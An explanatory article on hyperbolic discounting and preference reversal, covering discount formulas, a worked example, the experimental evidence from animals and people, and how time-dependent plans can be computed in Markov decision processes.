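# Preference reversal, replanning and time-dependent policies in hyperbolic discounting

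## What are hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal?

Hyperbolic discounting is a model of how people and animals value delayed rewards. In this model, a reward loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, then more and more slowly. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use the model largely because it predicts preference reversal, in which a person or animal switches preference between two rewards with fixed dates as those dates approach, despite learning nothing new.

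*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives the example of a hyperbolic discounter who prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days. After 30 days, the second choice has become the same as the first, so the agent takes the 100 dollars despite having planned to wait.

### Discount functions

A discount function d(t) is the weight that an agent now gives to a reward that arrives after t steps, where a step can be a day, a minute or a move in a game. Multiplying a reward by its weight gives its present value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) allows any discount function with values between 0 and 1, provided that d(0) = 1, so that an immediate reward counts in full.

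Economics and reinforcement learning (machine learning from rewards) usually use exponential discounting, d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Each extra step of delay cuts a reward's value by the same proportion. If γ is 0.9, each step cuts the value by a tenth, whether that step falls tomorrow or next year.

Hyperbolic discounting uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt) instead, where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's value, while increasing the delay from ten steps to eleven reduces the value by only a twelfth. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, describe the difference using the discount rate, which is how fast the weight falls relative to its current size. A constant rate produces the exponential curve, and a declining rate produces a hyperbolic one. For 1/(1 + kt), with time treated as continuous, the rate is k/(1 + kt), which starts at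 k and falls toward zero.

The third form, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, gives the present a weight of 1 and an outcome t steps away a weight of βδ^t. When β is below 1, it reduces the weight of every future outcome by the same factor, in addition to the exponential discounting from δ. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, adopted this form because it imitates the main feature of the hyperbola and is almost as easy to work with mathematically as the exponential.

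Strictly speaking, these functions discount satisfaction, not money. Ericson and Laibson (2018) point out in *Intertemporal Choice* that someone with enough cash to cover the wait may hardly care when a payment arrives, however impatient they are about pleasures. The main example below therefore uses units of reward.

### Delay and date

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguishes two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. The champagne that Strotz expects to drink next September 26 may get its weight from how far away the day is, or from the date itself, which is Strotz's birthday. Only the weight based on distance changes as September approaches.

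In d(t), t is the delay counted from the agent's current moment. Suppose an agent instead fixed hyperbolic weights to dates once and for all, 1/11 to date 10 and 1/13 to date 12. When date 10 arrived, the weights would be unchanged, and so would the agent's preferences. Ericson and Laibson make the general point that if a person's successive selves all agree on one set of weights for dates, their preferences stay consistent even when the weights are not exponential. A hyperbolic curve therefore produces a reversal only if the agent also recounts delays from the present as time passes.

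Another kind of agent has a discount factor that changes with calendar time. In an example from *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023), an agent with a factor of 0.95 prefers a higher, delayed reward, but one step later its factor drops to 0.75 and it abandons the plan. This agent has become more impatient, whereas a hyperbolic discounter keeps the same k throughout and only the delays shrink.

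### Sixty units, or a hundred two steps later

Suppose an agent can choose between 60 units of reward at one date and 100 units two steps later, with k = 1. When the smaller reward is t steps away, its present value is 60/(1 + t) and that of the larger reward is 100/(3 + t).

| Steps until the 60 | Present value of the 60 | Present value of the 100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.45 | 7.69 | 100 |
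| 3 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 100 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | neither |
| 1 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 60 |
| 0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 60 |

Ten steps before the choice, the agent prefers to wait for the larger reward of 100 rather than take the earlier reward of 60. Its preference switches when the smaller reward is two steps away, and at the moment of choice it values the 60 at nearly twice the 100.

The preference reverses because waiting increases the reward by a fixed factor, while the discounting over the extra delay gets steeper as the rewards get closer. Tannira and Bettencourt's rule is to wait if the reward grows by a larger factor than discounting takes away over the same interval. Here waiting always multiplies the reward by 100/60, or about 1.67. The two extra steps of delay divide value by 13/11, or about 1.18, when the smaller reward is ten steps away, but by 3 when it is available immediately.

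The switching point has a general formula. Call the smaller reward a and the larger b, and let them lie D steps apart. The agent is indifferent at the delay t for which

a/(1 + kt) = b/(1 + k(t + D)).

Cross-multiplying gives a(1 + kt + kD) = b(1 + kt). Moving the terms in t to one side leaves a(1 + kD) − b = kt(b − a), and so

t* = (a(1 + kD) − b) / (k(b − a)).

With the numbers above, this is (180 − 100)/40 = 2. In the dollar case, with a one-day step and k = 1, it is (200 − 110)/10 = 9, so that agent's preference reverses when the 100 dollars is nine days away.

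The agent prefers the larger reward when further away than t* and the smaller one when closer. A reversal can therefore occur only if t* is positive, which requires b to be less than a(1 + kD). In the example, the larger reward must be between 60 and 180 units; if it is more than 180, the agent waits for it even when the 60 units are available immediately. The agent must also first compare the rewards from further away than t*, since otherwise it prefers the smaller one from the start and does not reverse its preference.

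The same condition requires the impatience parameter k to exceed (b − a)/(aD), which is one third in the example. Above this threshold, a more impatient agent switches earlier, but always less than three steps before the smaller reward. This is because the formula rearranges to t* = aD/(b − a) − 1/k, and the first term is 3 in the example.

Exponential discounting behaves differently. The larger reward's value divided by the smaller's is

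bγ^(t + D) / (aγ^t) = (b/a)γ^D,

and t has dropped out. With γ = 0.9 the ratio is 1.35 at every distance, so the agent always prefers to wait. With γ = 0.7 it is about 0.82, so the agent always prefers the 60. The second agent is impatient, but it never changes its mind. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces preference reversals to this difference: the relative weight of two delays a fixed distance apart depends on t under hyperbolic discounting and is constant under exponential discounting. Economists call the exponential agent time-consistent, meaning that a plan it judges best now it will still judge best later if nothing unexpected happens, and Strotz proved that only discounting at a constant rate guarantees this.

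A quasi-hyperbolic agent also reverses its preference, but at a different point. Laibson illustrated the function with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. While both rewards lie in the future, β multiplies both and cancels, so the 100 is worth about 1.63 times the 60. One step before the choice, the 100 is still valued at 58.2 and the 60 at 35.6. When the 60 becomes available, β no longer applies to it, and the agent takes it because the 100 is worth only 58.8. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, treats this as a real difference between the models: the quasi-hyperbolic agent chooses consistently until the smaller reward is imminent, while a pure hyperbolic discounter can switch earlier.

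Costs can also produce reversals. Ericson and Laibson consider exercise that has an immediate cost and a later health benefit, with δ = 1. If the cost is 6, the benefit is 8 and β is ½, exercising today is worth −6 + ½(8) = −2, so the agent naps instead. Exercising tomorrow is worth ½(−6 + 8) = +1, so the agent plans to do it then. When tomorrow comes, exercising is again worth −2, and the agent naps again.

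### Where the idea came from

Strotz, an economist, concluded that a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will generally not carry it out, even if every expectation behind the plan comes true. Strotz also described the remedy of commitment, which means acting now to remove a later option or make it less attractive, but did not settle on a formula for the discount function. Phelps and Pollak introduced the weights β and δ in 1968, but to model how much one generation cares about the generations after it.

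Psychologists came to the subject through experiments on animals. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, took up Strotz's suggestion that the value of a goal falls quickly over short delays and gradually over long ones. Ainslie had already shown, in *Impulse control in pigeons*, that a few birds would peck a key whose only effect was to remove a later temptation. The formula 1/(1 + kt) is usually credited to Mazur (1987). In Mazur's procedure, as *Local analysis of behaviour in the adjusting-delay task* describes it, the subject chooses repeatedly between one reward after a fixed delay and another, typically larger, whose delay the experimenter adjusts until the subject is indifferent. Laibson (1997) combined the two lines of research by applying Phelps and Pollak's weights to conflict within one person, and used them to explain why people might want savings that are hard to access.

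### States, actions, policies and plans

The examples so far each involve a single choice. Researchers in reinforcement learning model sequences of choices as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state is the situation the agent is in, and the transition probabilities are the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible next state.

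Skalse and Abate use a gym membership as an example. In the first state, the agent can buy a membership for a reward of −1 or go home for 0. If it buys, it moves to a second state, where it can exercise for −16 or go home for 0. Exercise leads to a third state, where the agent enjoys the benefits for a reward of 30 and the episode ends.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the state ("if you are a member, exercise") and time-dependent if it also depends on how much time has passed. A plan is the policy an agent intends, at a given moment, to follow from then on. Replanning means making a new plan at each step, measuring delays from that step.

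To compare actions, the agent needs their Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward to expect from taking that action and then following a stated policy. For an exponential discounter the Bellman equation gives the Q-values of the best policy:

Q(state, action) = immediate reward + γ × (expected Q-value of the best action in the next state).

The agent can solve the problem backwards from the end. With γ = 0.9, enjoying the benefits is worth 30, so exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, and buying the membership is worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9. Both are better than going home. At the door, the agent only needs to know that the second state is worth 11, and it can rely on that value because it will still assign the same value when it gets there.

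A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 has no such number. At the door, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. The part of the plan after the purchase is worth +2 at the door but −1 inside, and multiplying −1 by a discount factor cannot give +2. Hyperbolic weights also shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so a steady stream of rewards in a task that never ends would have infinite value. Skalse and Abate therefore assume for most of their results that the task is sure to end.

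The discount function alone does not determine whether this agent exercises, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* also observes. An agent that keeps to the plan it made at the door will exercise, and an observer would see no reversal. An agent that replans after paying will go home, one unit worse off than if it had never come in.

### The assistance setting

The question becomes practical when an AI assistant observes or predicts a person's choices and acts to benefit them. The help can be light. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an AI agent ranks the available actions, and a support system lets the person choose from a set of the top-ranked ones. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin and Swaroop, 2024) goes further. It models the person as an agent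 planning in an MDP, perhaps with a very low discount factor, and lets the AI intervene on the MDP's parameters so that the person keeps up long efforts with little immediate reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of Skalse and Abate's paper, infers a person's rewards from their actions, and an assistant can use it to learn what the person values. All of these approaches depend on a model of how the person gets from rewards to actions. If an assistant asks ten steps ahead whether the person will take the 60 or wait for the 100, the person will say they plan to wait. If the assistant arranges its help around that answer and the person replans, they will take the 60 before the help arrives.

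## Do people and animals change their choice as a reward comes closer?

People and animals often do change their choice, though less regularly than the example of the 60 and the 100 units suggests. Pigeons and people tend to prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are far away, and the smaller, earlier one when it is close. But few researchers have asked the same people to choose again as the date approached. Those who did found a large shift toward immediate pleasure when the reward was a snack, and weak or contradictory shifts when it was money.

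### The same choice from different distances

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, offered six pigeons two keys. Pecking the green key brought two seconds of food after D seconds, and pecking the white key brought four seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute, so choosing the earlier reward did not make the next trial start sooner.

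D started at 0.01 seconds, and all six birds came to prefer the smaller reward. Ainslie and Herrnstein then raised D step by step to 12 seconds for three of the birds. For the other three, they raised it directly to 12 seconds and then gradually lowered it. Every bird switched to the larger reward at some D between 0.01 and 8 seconds. When D returned to 0.01 seconds, four birds went back to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one on every trial. The delays were the same as at the start, so a fixed discount function cannot explain why those two birds changed their preference. After 11 months and 320 sessions, they may have learned to wait.

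Green, Fisher, Perlow and Sherman (1981) varied when pigeons chose between two rewards and kept the timing of the rewards fixed. Holt's *Temporal Discounting* (2009) describes each trial as a 30-second choice period followed by a 10-second period in which the food arrived. The keys lit up at different points in the choice period, for example 25 or 5 seconds before the food period. Each pigeon strongly preferred the larger reward when it chose well before the food period and the smaller one when it chose shortly before it.

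Researchers studying people have mostly used money, often hypothetical. Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994) asked people to choose between hypothetical payments such as $20 and $50, with a constant gap between the two dates. Holt reports that people chose the $50 more often the further off both payments were. Kirby and Herrnstein, in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), found that 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both shrank.

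In each case, the researchers compared choices about near rewards with separate choices about distant ones. None of them observed a person or animal change a choice already made. The pigeons had no chance to, because both keys went dark after the first peck.

### Asking once and asking again

In most studies of people, researchers ask about near and far dates in one sitting. For example, Keren and Roelofsma (1995) offered two payments four weeks apart. They found that 82% of people preferred the smaller, earlier payment when it was immediate, but only 37% did when it was 26 weeks away. They did not ask the same people again 26 weeks later, so the results don't show how many of those who chose to wait would have changed their minds.

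Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, argue that someone who prefers a smaller, sooner reward when it is immediate, but a larger, later one when both are distant, will not necessarily change their choice as the rewards come closer. They imagine a teenage boy who prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks because he wants to buy his girlfriend a present and her birthday is three weeks away. He also prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26, since both dates fall after the birthday. His answers look like those of a hyperbolic discounter, but they don't imply that he will prefer the $100 when week 26 arrives.

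To observe a reversal, researchers need a longitudinal study, in which they give the same person the same choice again as the date approaches. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, calls this the more direct test, but recommends it only for studies mainly about how robust present bias is, because it is harder to organise and some participants drop out.

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties that one-session studies tend to conflate. Suppose a person says today how much they would need to receive in a week to give up $100 now, and how much they would need in week 5 to give up $100 in week 4. In week 4, when the $100 is available immediately, they answer the second question again.

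| Property | Answers that match | Hyperbolic discounter with a fixed k |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Today's answer about now and today's answer about week 4 | No match |
| Time invariance | Today's answer about now and week 4's answer about now | Match |
| Time consistency | Today's answer about week 4 and the answer given in week 4 | No match |

If two pairs among the three answers match, the third pair must match too, and Halevy proves the same for preferences in general. A one-session study tests only stationarity, which here is a property of preferences, separate from whether a policy is stationary. To infer a later reversal from such a study, researchers have to assume time invariance, meaning that the person will feel about "now" in four weeks as they feel about it today. That assumption fails for the boy with the birthday present.

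### What happens when researchers ask again

Ainslie and Haendel (1983) ran the earliest of these tests that Read and colleagues discuss. They offered 23 patients in a substance-abuse programme a sum of money on the coming Friday or 25% more on the following Monday. On Friday the patients could choose again, and the most common change was to take the smaller sum at once. The patients could have learned from earlier rounds, or from each other, that their first choice was not binding, so they may have given it little thought or said what sounded respectable.

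Sayman and Öncüler (2009) used nearly the same design with 38 MBA students and got the opposite result. Most changes went from the smaller payment to the larger one as the smaller one came closer. Read and colleagues suggest that peer influence might explain both results. Recovering addicts who discuss the offer may encourage each other to take cash for the weekend, while business students on a negotiation course may encourage each other to choose the higher return.

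To remove that influence, Read and colleagues ran two experiments by email, in which each person chose alone and had no reason to think the first choice was provisional. Participants chose several weeks before the smaller payment was due and again immediately before it. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that most people who change their minds will become less patient. In both experiments, people were as likely to become more patient as they were to become less patient.

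An experiment with snacks gave a much clearer result. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose from two healthy and four unhealthy snacks for delivery a week later, then unexpectedly let them choose again on the day of delivery. Ericson and Laibson report that, across all conditions, 51% chose an unhealthy snack for the following week and 83% chose one to eat immediately.

Read and van Leeuwen also varied hunger by asking people to choose food, and delivering it, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Among people who had recently eaten both times, unhealthy choices rose from 26% in advance to 70% at delivery. Among people who were hungry both times, they rose from 78% to 92%, with little room to rise further. Hunger was similar at both choices within each group, so hunger alone cannot explain the change. But it had a large effect, since the hungry group chose unhealthy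 food more often in advance (78%) than the recently fed group did at delivery (70%).

Halevy's experiments also used money, but with better controls than earlier ones. The participants were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who had to attend weekly tutorials anyway and so could collect later payments without an extra trip. On each line of a list, students chose between $100 and a sum from $99 to $110 a week later. The line where a student switched showed the smallest sum that student would wait for. Halevy analysed the answers of 117 students who repeated the task after four weeks, and of 59 more who repeated it after five weeks in a second experiment.

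Of the 117 students, 56 gave the same answer in week 4 as they had in advance. Of the 61 who changed, 37 became less patient and 24 more patient, a split not statistically distinguishable from an even one. The second experiment gave similar results. In the main experiment, 25 of the 61 who changed would have passed a one-session test, because their two answers on the first day matched. Only three students showed exactly the pattern of an agent with a fixed hyperbolic curve, and only five of the 59 did in the second experiment.

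Those last counts are weaker evidence against hyperbolic discounting than they appear. In the main experiment, students wanted $103.68 on average to wait a week from today. For a hyperbolic discounter, that implies a k of about 0.037 per week and a demand of about $103.20 for the same wait four weeks ahead. Halevy's lists moved in one-dollar steps, so this person would switch on the same line both times and appear stationary. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter would be easier to detect, because even a β of 0.97 would make the two answers differ by about three dollars. The experiment is therefore good evidence against widespread present bias about money, but it could easily miss mild hyperbolic discounting. Such mild discounting also can't explain students whose impatience changed noticeably between the two sessions.

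Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) compared money with unpleasant work. They estimated β at 0.97 for money, close to no present bias, and at 0.89 for effort. Halevy doubts that the type of reward explains the difference, because participants made their first decisions about effort in the laboratory and later ones online, and the payment scheme gave the decisions unequal chances of being carried out. In a replication that made those chances equal, people's planned and later allocations of effort differed significantly only at high interest rates.

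### How strong is the present bias?

If δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, a quasi-hyperbolic agent plans to wait for any larger reward. But when the smaller reward becomes available, the agent takes it unless the larger one is worth more than 1/β times as much. The table applies this rule to estimates of β that Ericson and Laibson collect. For effort, the premium is the extra work a person would accept to postpone it.

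| Decision | Estimated β | Premium needed to keep the agent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Money, Augenblick and colleagues | 0.97 | 3% |
| Effort, same study | 0.89 | 12% |
| Food consumption of pensioners short of cash | 0.91 to 0.94 | 6% to 10% |
| Squirts of juice or water for thirsty people | 0.52 | 92% |
| Saving and borrowing over a lifetime | 0.5 | 100% |
| Job search by low- and moderate-wage workers | 0.4 to 0.5 | 100% to 150% |

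In the example of the 60 and the 100 units, the premium is 67%, and only the last three estimates are low enough to make a quasi-hyperbolic agent give up the 100. Laibson and colleagues arrived at 0.5 by finding the value that made a model of lifetime consumption match household data, not by observing people reverse their choices, so their estimate depends on the rest of the model.

Choices about money probably give a weak signal of impatience because people need not enjoy money on the day they receive it. Ericson and Laibson cite an experiment in which participants had chosen a smaller cheque immediately over a larger one in two weeks. Only about half of them cashed the cheque within those two weeks. The others can hardly have been impatient to spend the money.

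Using real money seems to matter less. Cheung reports that a meta-analysis by Cheung, Tymula and Wang found no effect of hypothetical rewards on estimates of present bias. Cheung still advises economists to pay real rewards where they can, but warns that if an immediate payment is safer or easier to collect than a later one, people will choose it more often for that reason, and the researcher will overestimate their present bias.

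### Other reasons to change one's mind

Someone who doubts that a later reward will arrive has a good reason to take the sooner one. Read and colleagues compare immediate payment to cash and delayed payment to a post-dated cheque. A person who thinks the cheque might bounce may sensibly take $100 in cash over a cheque for $110. If both payments are cheques, they carry about the same risk, so the $110 is better. These choices look hyperbolic when made in one sitting. But if the earlier cheque proves good on its date, the later one is probably good too, so the person still waits for the $110. Correctly foreseen risk therefore produces the one-session pattern without a reversal over time, even though an unknown risk of loss can generate a hyperbolic curve.

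In Halevy's data, 15 of the 117 students gave different answers about now and about week 4, and then kept to what they had said about week 4. About half were less patient about the present, as we would expect if they distrusted the experimenter. The rest were less patient about the later dates, perhaps because they expected to miss more tutorials as term went on.

People may foresee risk incorrectly, or react to it in ways that standard theory does not allow. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, argue that people have a disproportionate preference for certainty, which can look like present bias because only the present is certain. Unlike the cautious holder of a cheque, a person with this preference may actually reverse their choice, because the earlier payment becomes certain when its date arrives while the later one stays slightly uncertain. To separate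 this effect from discounting, researchers have to make the immediate reward as uncertain as the delayed one.

Sometimes people do not know when a reward will come. In the marshmallow test, children could have one sweet now or two when the experimenter returned, and some waited before giving up. McGuire and Kable, whom Ericson and Laibson cite, suggest that these children were learning about the wait. If the experimenter has been gone a long time, a child may reasonably conclude that the return is still far off. On this account, children should give up because the wait has been long, and those who know the return time should not give up for this reason. A hyperbolic discounter who knows the return time has less reason to give up as it gets nearer.

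People can also change their choice because they learn something about themselves. Christensen-Szalanski (1984) found that many women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds during painful labour, and other researchers have often cited this as an example of hyperbolic discounting. Read and colleagues point out that almost all of these women were first-time mothers, and that women who had been through labour before mostly kept to their plan. Steep discounting should affect both groups, whereas misjudging the pain in advance should mainly affect women who had never felt it.

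Changes in circumstances can have the same effect. In the main experiment, Halevy identified 25 students who always took the immediate $100 in at least one of the two sessions, as someone short of cash might. They made up about a fifth of the sample but 18 of the 37 students who became less patient. A need for cash could explain this, but very impatient people would also behave this way. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by measuring people's finances at both dates.

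Changes of circumstance can push people toward impatience more often than toward patience, so a one-sided shift can occur without hyperbolic discounting. Suppose that on three days out of four a person will enjoy a chocolate bar 1 unit more than an apple, and on the fourth day will enjoy the apple 5 units more. A week ahead, without knowing which kind of day it will be, the person should order the apple, because it is better by 0.5 units on average. On the day itself, there is a three-in-four chance that they will want to swap it for the chocolate. A group of many such people would therefore show a large shift from apples to chocolate.

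Read and van Leeuwen's result therefore does not settle what causes the reversal. Read and colleagues make the related objection that the experiment recorded which snacks people chose, while the idea that chocolate gives its pleasure early and fruit its benefits late is an assumption. Finding out whether people want to keep the option of swapping could help. Someone who was merely unsure what they would prefer on the day would want to keep it, while a hyperbolic discounter who foresaw the reversal might want to remove it.

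According to the magazine The Psychologist, Read and colleagues favour two other explanations over hyperbolic discounting. In visceral arousal theory, people who feel a physical need such as hunger put it ahead of their longer-term aims. In temporal construal theory, people think about distant events in terms of general goals, such as eating well, and about near events in terms of concrete needs. Visceral arousal would explain why choices shift so much more for snacks than for gift certificates, which a single discount function for all rewards cannot explain. Hunger also made a large difference in the snack experiment, but the well-fed people changed their choices too, so strong hunger cannot be the whole explanation.

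The last group of explanations concerns how people judge delays and distant rewards. Some people may compare delays by proportion, so that the difference between no delay and one day seems large, while the difference between 100 and 101 days seems tiny. They would reverse their choices much as a hyperbolic discounter does. Gabaix and Laibson, whose model Ericson and Laibson describe, suppose that people see distant rewards unclearly and so rely on a general guess about what rewards are worth. They then respond too little to a large future reward, even if they are not impatient at all. If this is right, people should seem more patient when they can picture the later reward more accurately, which hyperbolic discounting does not predict.

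Judgements of delay can also mislead researchers about the shape of the discount curve. In Thaler's early survey (1981), people required an annual return of 20% to 30% for waiting three to five years, and 40% to 345% for waiting a month. This looks like a falling discount rate, but subadditivity could produce the same numbers without any preference reversal. Subadditivity is economists' term for people's tendency to discount more over a period when researchers divide it into shorter pieces. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by keeping the gap between two rewards the same and moving both further away. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people will become more patient, while subadditivity alone predicts no change in choice. Green, Myerson and Macaux, in *Temporal discounting when the choice is between two delayed rewards*, found that people discounted the later reward less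 as the sooner one moved further away, which subadditivity alone cannot explain.

### Does the curve 1/(1 + kt) fit?

A roughly hyperbolic curve describes choices made in one sitting well. In *Discounting of delayed rewards*, Myerson and Green (1995) found that hyperbola-like functions described individual young adults' choices between immediate and delayed hypothetical money better than exponential ones did. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* notes that hyperbolic discount rates also correlate with many kinds of unhealthy behaviour. That correlation is weak evidence of reversals because, as Cheung explains, impatience alone makes people more short-sighted in general, even if they never reverse their choices.

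The exact formula does less well. Green, Fristoe and Myerson located the delays at which people were indifferent between two hypothetical payments. If the smaller payment a is t away and the larger payment b is T away, the hyperbola implies that

T = (b/a)t + (b/a − 1)/k,

which is a straight line. Exponential discounting also gives a straight line, with a slope of 1. For most participants the points bent significantly away from a line, which counts against both formulas. The best-fitting k also fell from 0.022 for $50 to 0.008 for $1,250. In the simple model, k belongs to the person and should be the same for any amount.

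It is also unclear whether hyperbolic discounting explains these choices better than quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The pigeons that chose shortly before the food period preferred the smaller reward, although it had not yet arrived. Hyperbolic discounting allows such an early switch, but quasi-hyperbolic discounting allows it only if a pigeon's "present" lasts several seconds.

Evidence from rats and people supports the opposite conclusion. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports that a quasi-hyperbolic model explained individual rats' choices both when they foraged and when they chose between delayed rewards. Pinger (2017) found that people's agreement with the statement "I live for today and do not think about tomorrow" predicted their choices when the sooner payment was immediate, but not when both payments were in the future. Cheung says that surprisingly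 few studies allow a direct comparison of the two models, because psychologists and economists design their experiments around different ones.

The hardest test is to fit the curve to a person's choices and then predict where that person will reverse. Kable and Glimcher (2010) examined choices where each person's fitted hyperbola predicted a reversal when both rewards were delayed by another 60 days. Most people did not change their preference, and those who did were as likely to switch in the opposite direction as in the predicted one.

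Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022), in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, suspected that such tests had failed because they ignored the effect of amount on the discount rate, k. In a preregistered study, they used each person's choices to estimate separate discount rates for £820 and £1,000. They then wrote questions for which the hyperbolic model predicted that the person would switch from £1,000 when both payments were distant to £820 when the smaller one was immediate. They did the same with an exponential model, which can also produce reversals if the smaller amount has a higher discount rate.

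Very few of the 107 people in the final analysis reversed as predicted. Most chose the £820 both times, so they were more impatient than either model had predicted. The hyperbolic model still predicted the later answers better than the exponential one for 75 of the 107. When Glautier and colleagues fitted the models to all the answers together, a simple exponential with one discount rate fit best overall, although a hyperbola best described slightly more individuals.

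The test was severe, because the delays averaged about four months in the questions used for fitting and about 54 months in the later questions. Glautier and colleagues think that many of these people would have reversed at some shorter delay. Even so, putting each person's fitted k into a formula for the switching point, like the one for t*, would have given the wrong date for most of them.

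## Why does the best plan depend on elapsed time, and does that cause reversal?

A hyperbolic discounter's best plan can call for different actions in the same state, depending on how much time has passed since the agent made the plan. This time dependence doesn't cause preference reversal, because an agent can follow such a plan from start to finish without changing its mind. A hyperbolic discounter reverses its preferences because, as time passes, it measures delays from the current moment instead of from when it made the plan.

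### Why only exponential discounting is time-consistent

Strotz proved that an agent whose weights depend only on delay is time-consistent for every possible set of rewards only if it discounts exponentially. Proving this in discrete time takes little algebra, assuming all the weights are positive.

Take a reward a that arrives in t steps and a reward b that arrives one step after it. The agent is indifferent between them when a·d(t) = b·d(t + 1), or

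a/b = d(t + 1)/d(t).

Choose a and b so that this holds. One step later the same rewards are t − 1 and t steps away, and the agent is indifferent only if a/b = d(t)/d(t − 1). A time-consistent agent must be indifferent both times. If it were not, a slight change to one reward would make it prefer one option now and the other option a step later. So

d(t + 1)/d(t) = d(t)/d(t − 1)

for every t from 1 upwards. The ratio of each weight to the one before is therefore the same at all delays. Call it γ. Since d(0) = 1, it follows that d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and in general d(t) = γ^t.

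When an exponential discounter moves forward one step, the weight of every remaining reward grows by the same factor, 1/γ. This multiplies the value of every plan by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which plan is best.

The hyperbola with k = 1 fails the test because d(2)/d(1) is 2/3 while d(1)/d(0) is 1/2. One step before the earlier reward is available, the agent would give up an earlier reward of less than 66.7 units to get 100 units a step later. When the earlier reward arrives, the agent will give it up only if it is less than 50 units. Its preference therefore reverses for any earlier reward between 50 and 66.7 units.

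Strotz's proof concerns a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over continuous time. On the best plan, a little extra consumption has the same discounted value at every date, since otherwise the person would gain by moving some of it from one date to another. Strotz showed that applying this condition again later gives the same plan only if the discount weight falls at a constant proportional rate. In Strotz's example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years has stayed the same.

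Strotz extended the result to cases where satisfaction at one date depends on consumption at other dates, and to budget constraints of any complexity. The main condition is that the passage of time changes the problem only by shifting the discount function.

### Where the Bellman equation fails

An exponential discounter can use the Bellman equation to calculate today's value from tomorrow's by multiplying by γ. This works because today the agent weights rewards from tomorrow onwards by γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which are γ times the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on that it will give them tomorrow. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, no single number converts tomorrow's weights into today's.

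| Reward arrives | Weight today | Weight tomorrow | Today's weight ÷ tomorrow's |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 day | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| In 2 days | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| In 3 days | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| In 4 days | 1/5 | 1/4 | 4/5 |

In general the last column is d(t + 1)/d(t) = (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + 1)), which rises towards 1 as t grows. To turn tomorrow's value into today's, the agent would have to multiply rewards at different delays by different numbers. It can't do this from tomorrow's value alone, because that value is a single sum and the rewards in it can no longer be separated.

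This is why exercise was worth −1 inside the gym but +2 at the door. At the door, the effort counts half as much as it does inside, while the later benefit loses only a third of its value.

The Bellman equation also assumes that the action that is best by tomorrow's weights is best by today's weights too. An agent at the gym door wants to exercise, but once it is inside, the best action by the weights it has then is to go home. So even an agent that kept a separate record of every future reward could not build today's plan by looking up tomorrow's best action.

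Using the first hyperbolic weight, d(1) = 1/2, as the factor at every step keeps the equation but produces an exponential discounter with γ = 1/2. This agent values exercise at −1 once inside the gym, so it expects to go home and never buys the membership. The approximation therefore removes the preference reversal.

### A recursion over state and elapsed time

The agent can still compute its best plan step by step if it keeps track of elapsed time. Let n be the number of steps since it made the plan, and let V(s, n) be the most that it can expect to earn from state s onwards when it arrives there at step n, with every reward weighted as it was at the start. Then

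V(s, n) = max over a of E[d(n)R(s, a) + V(s′, n + 1)].

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. V is zero once the task has ended. Each reward gets its weight at the step when the agent earns it, so values are not discounted again as they pass back to earlier steps.

Taking the maximum in this equation is valid because, by step n, the agent cannot change the rewards it has already received. The remaining rewards keep the weights d(n), d(n + 1) and so on that they had when the agent first planned. The best continuation at step n is therefore the one the original plan should contain.

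In the gym example, the benefits arrive at step 2 and are worth 30/3 = 10. At step 1, exercising is worth −16/2 + 10 = 2, which is more than the 0 from going home. At step 0, buying the membership is worth −1 + 2 = 1, the same value as the earlier sum over the whole plan.

For an exponential discounter, V(s, n) is γ^n times V(s, 0). Dividing the recursion by γ^n gives the ordinary Bellman equation, so one number per state is enough. Other discount functions require a number for each combination of state and step. A task with 100 states and at most 50 steps would then need up to 5,000 values instead of 100.

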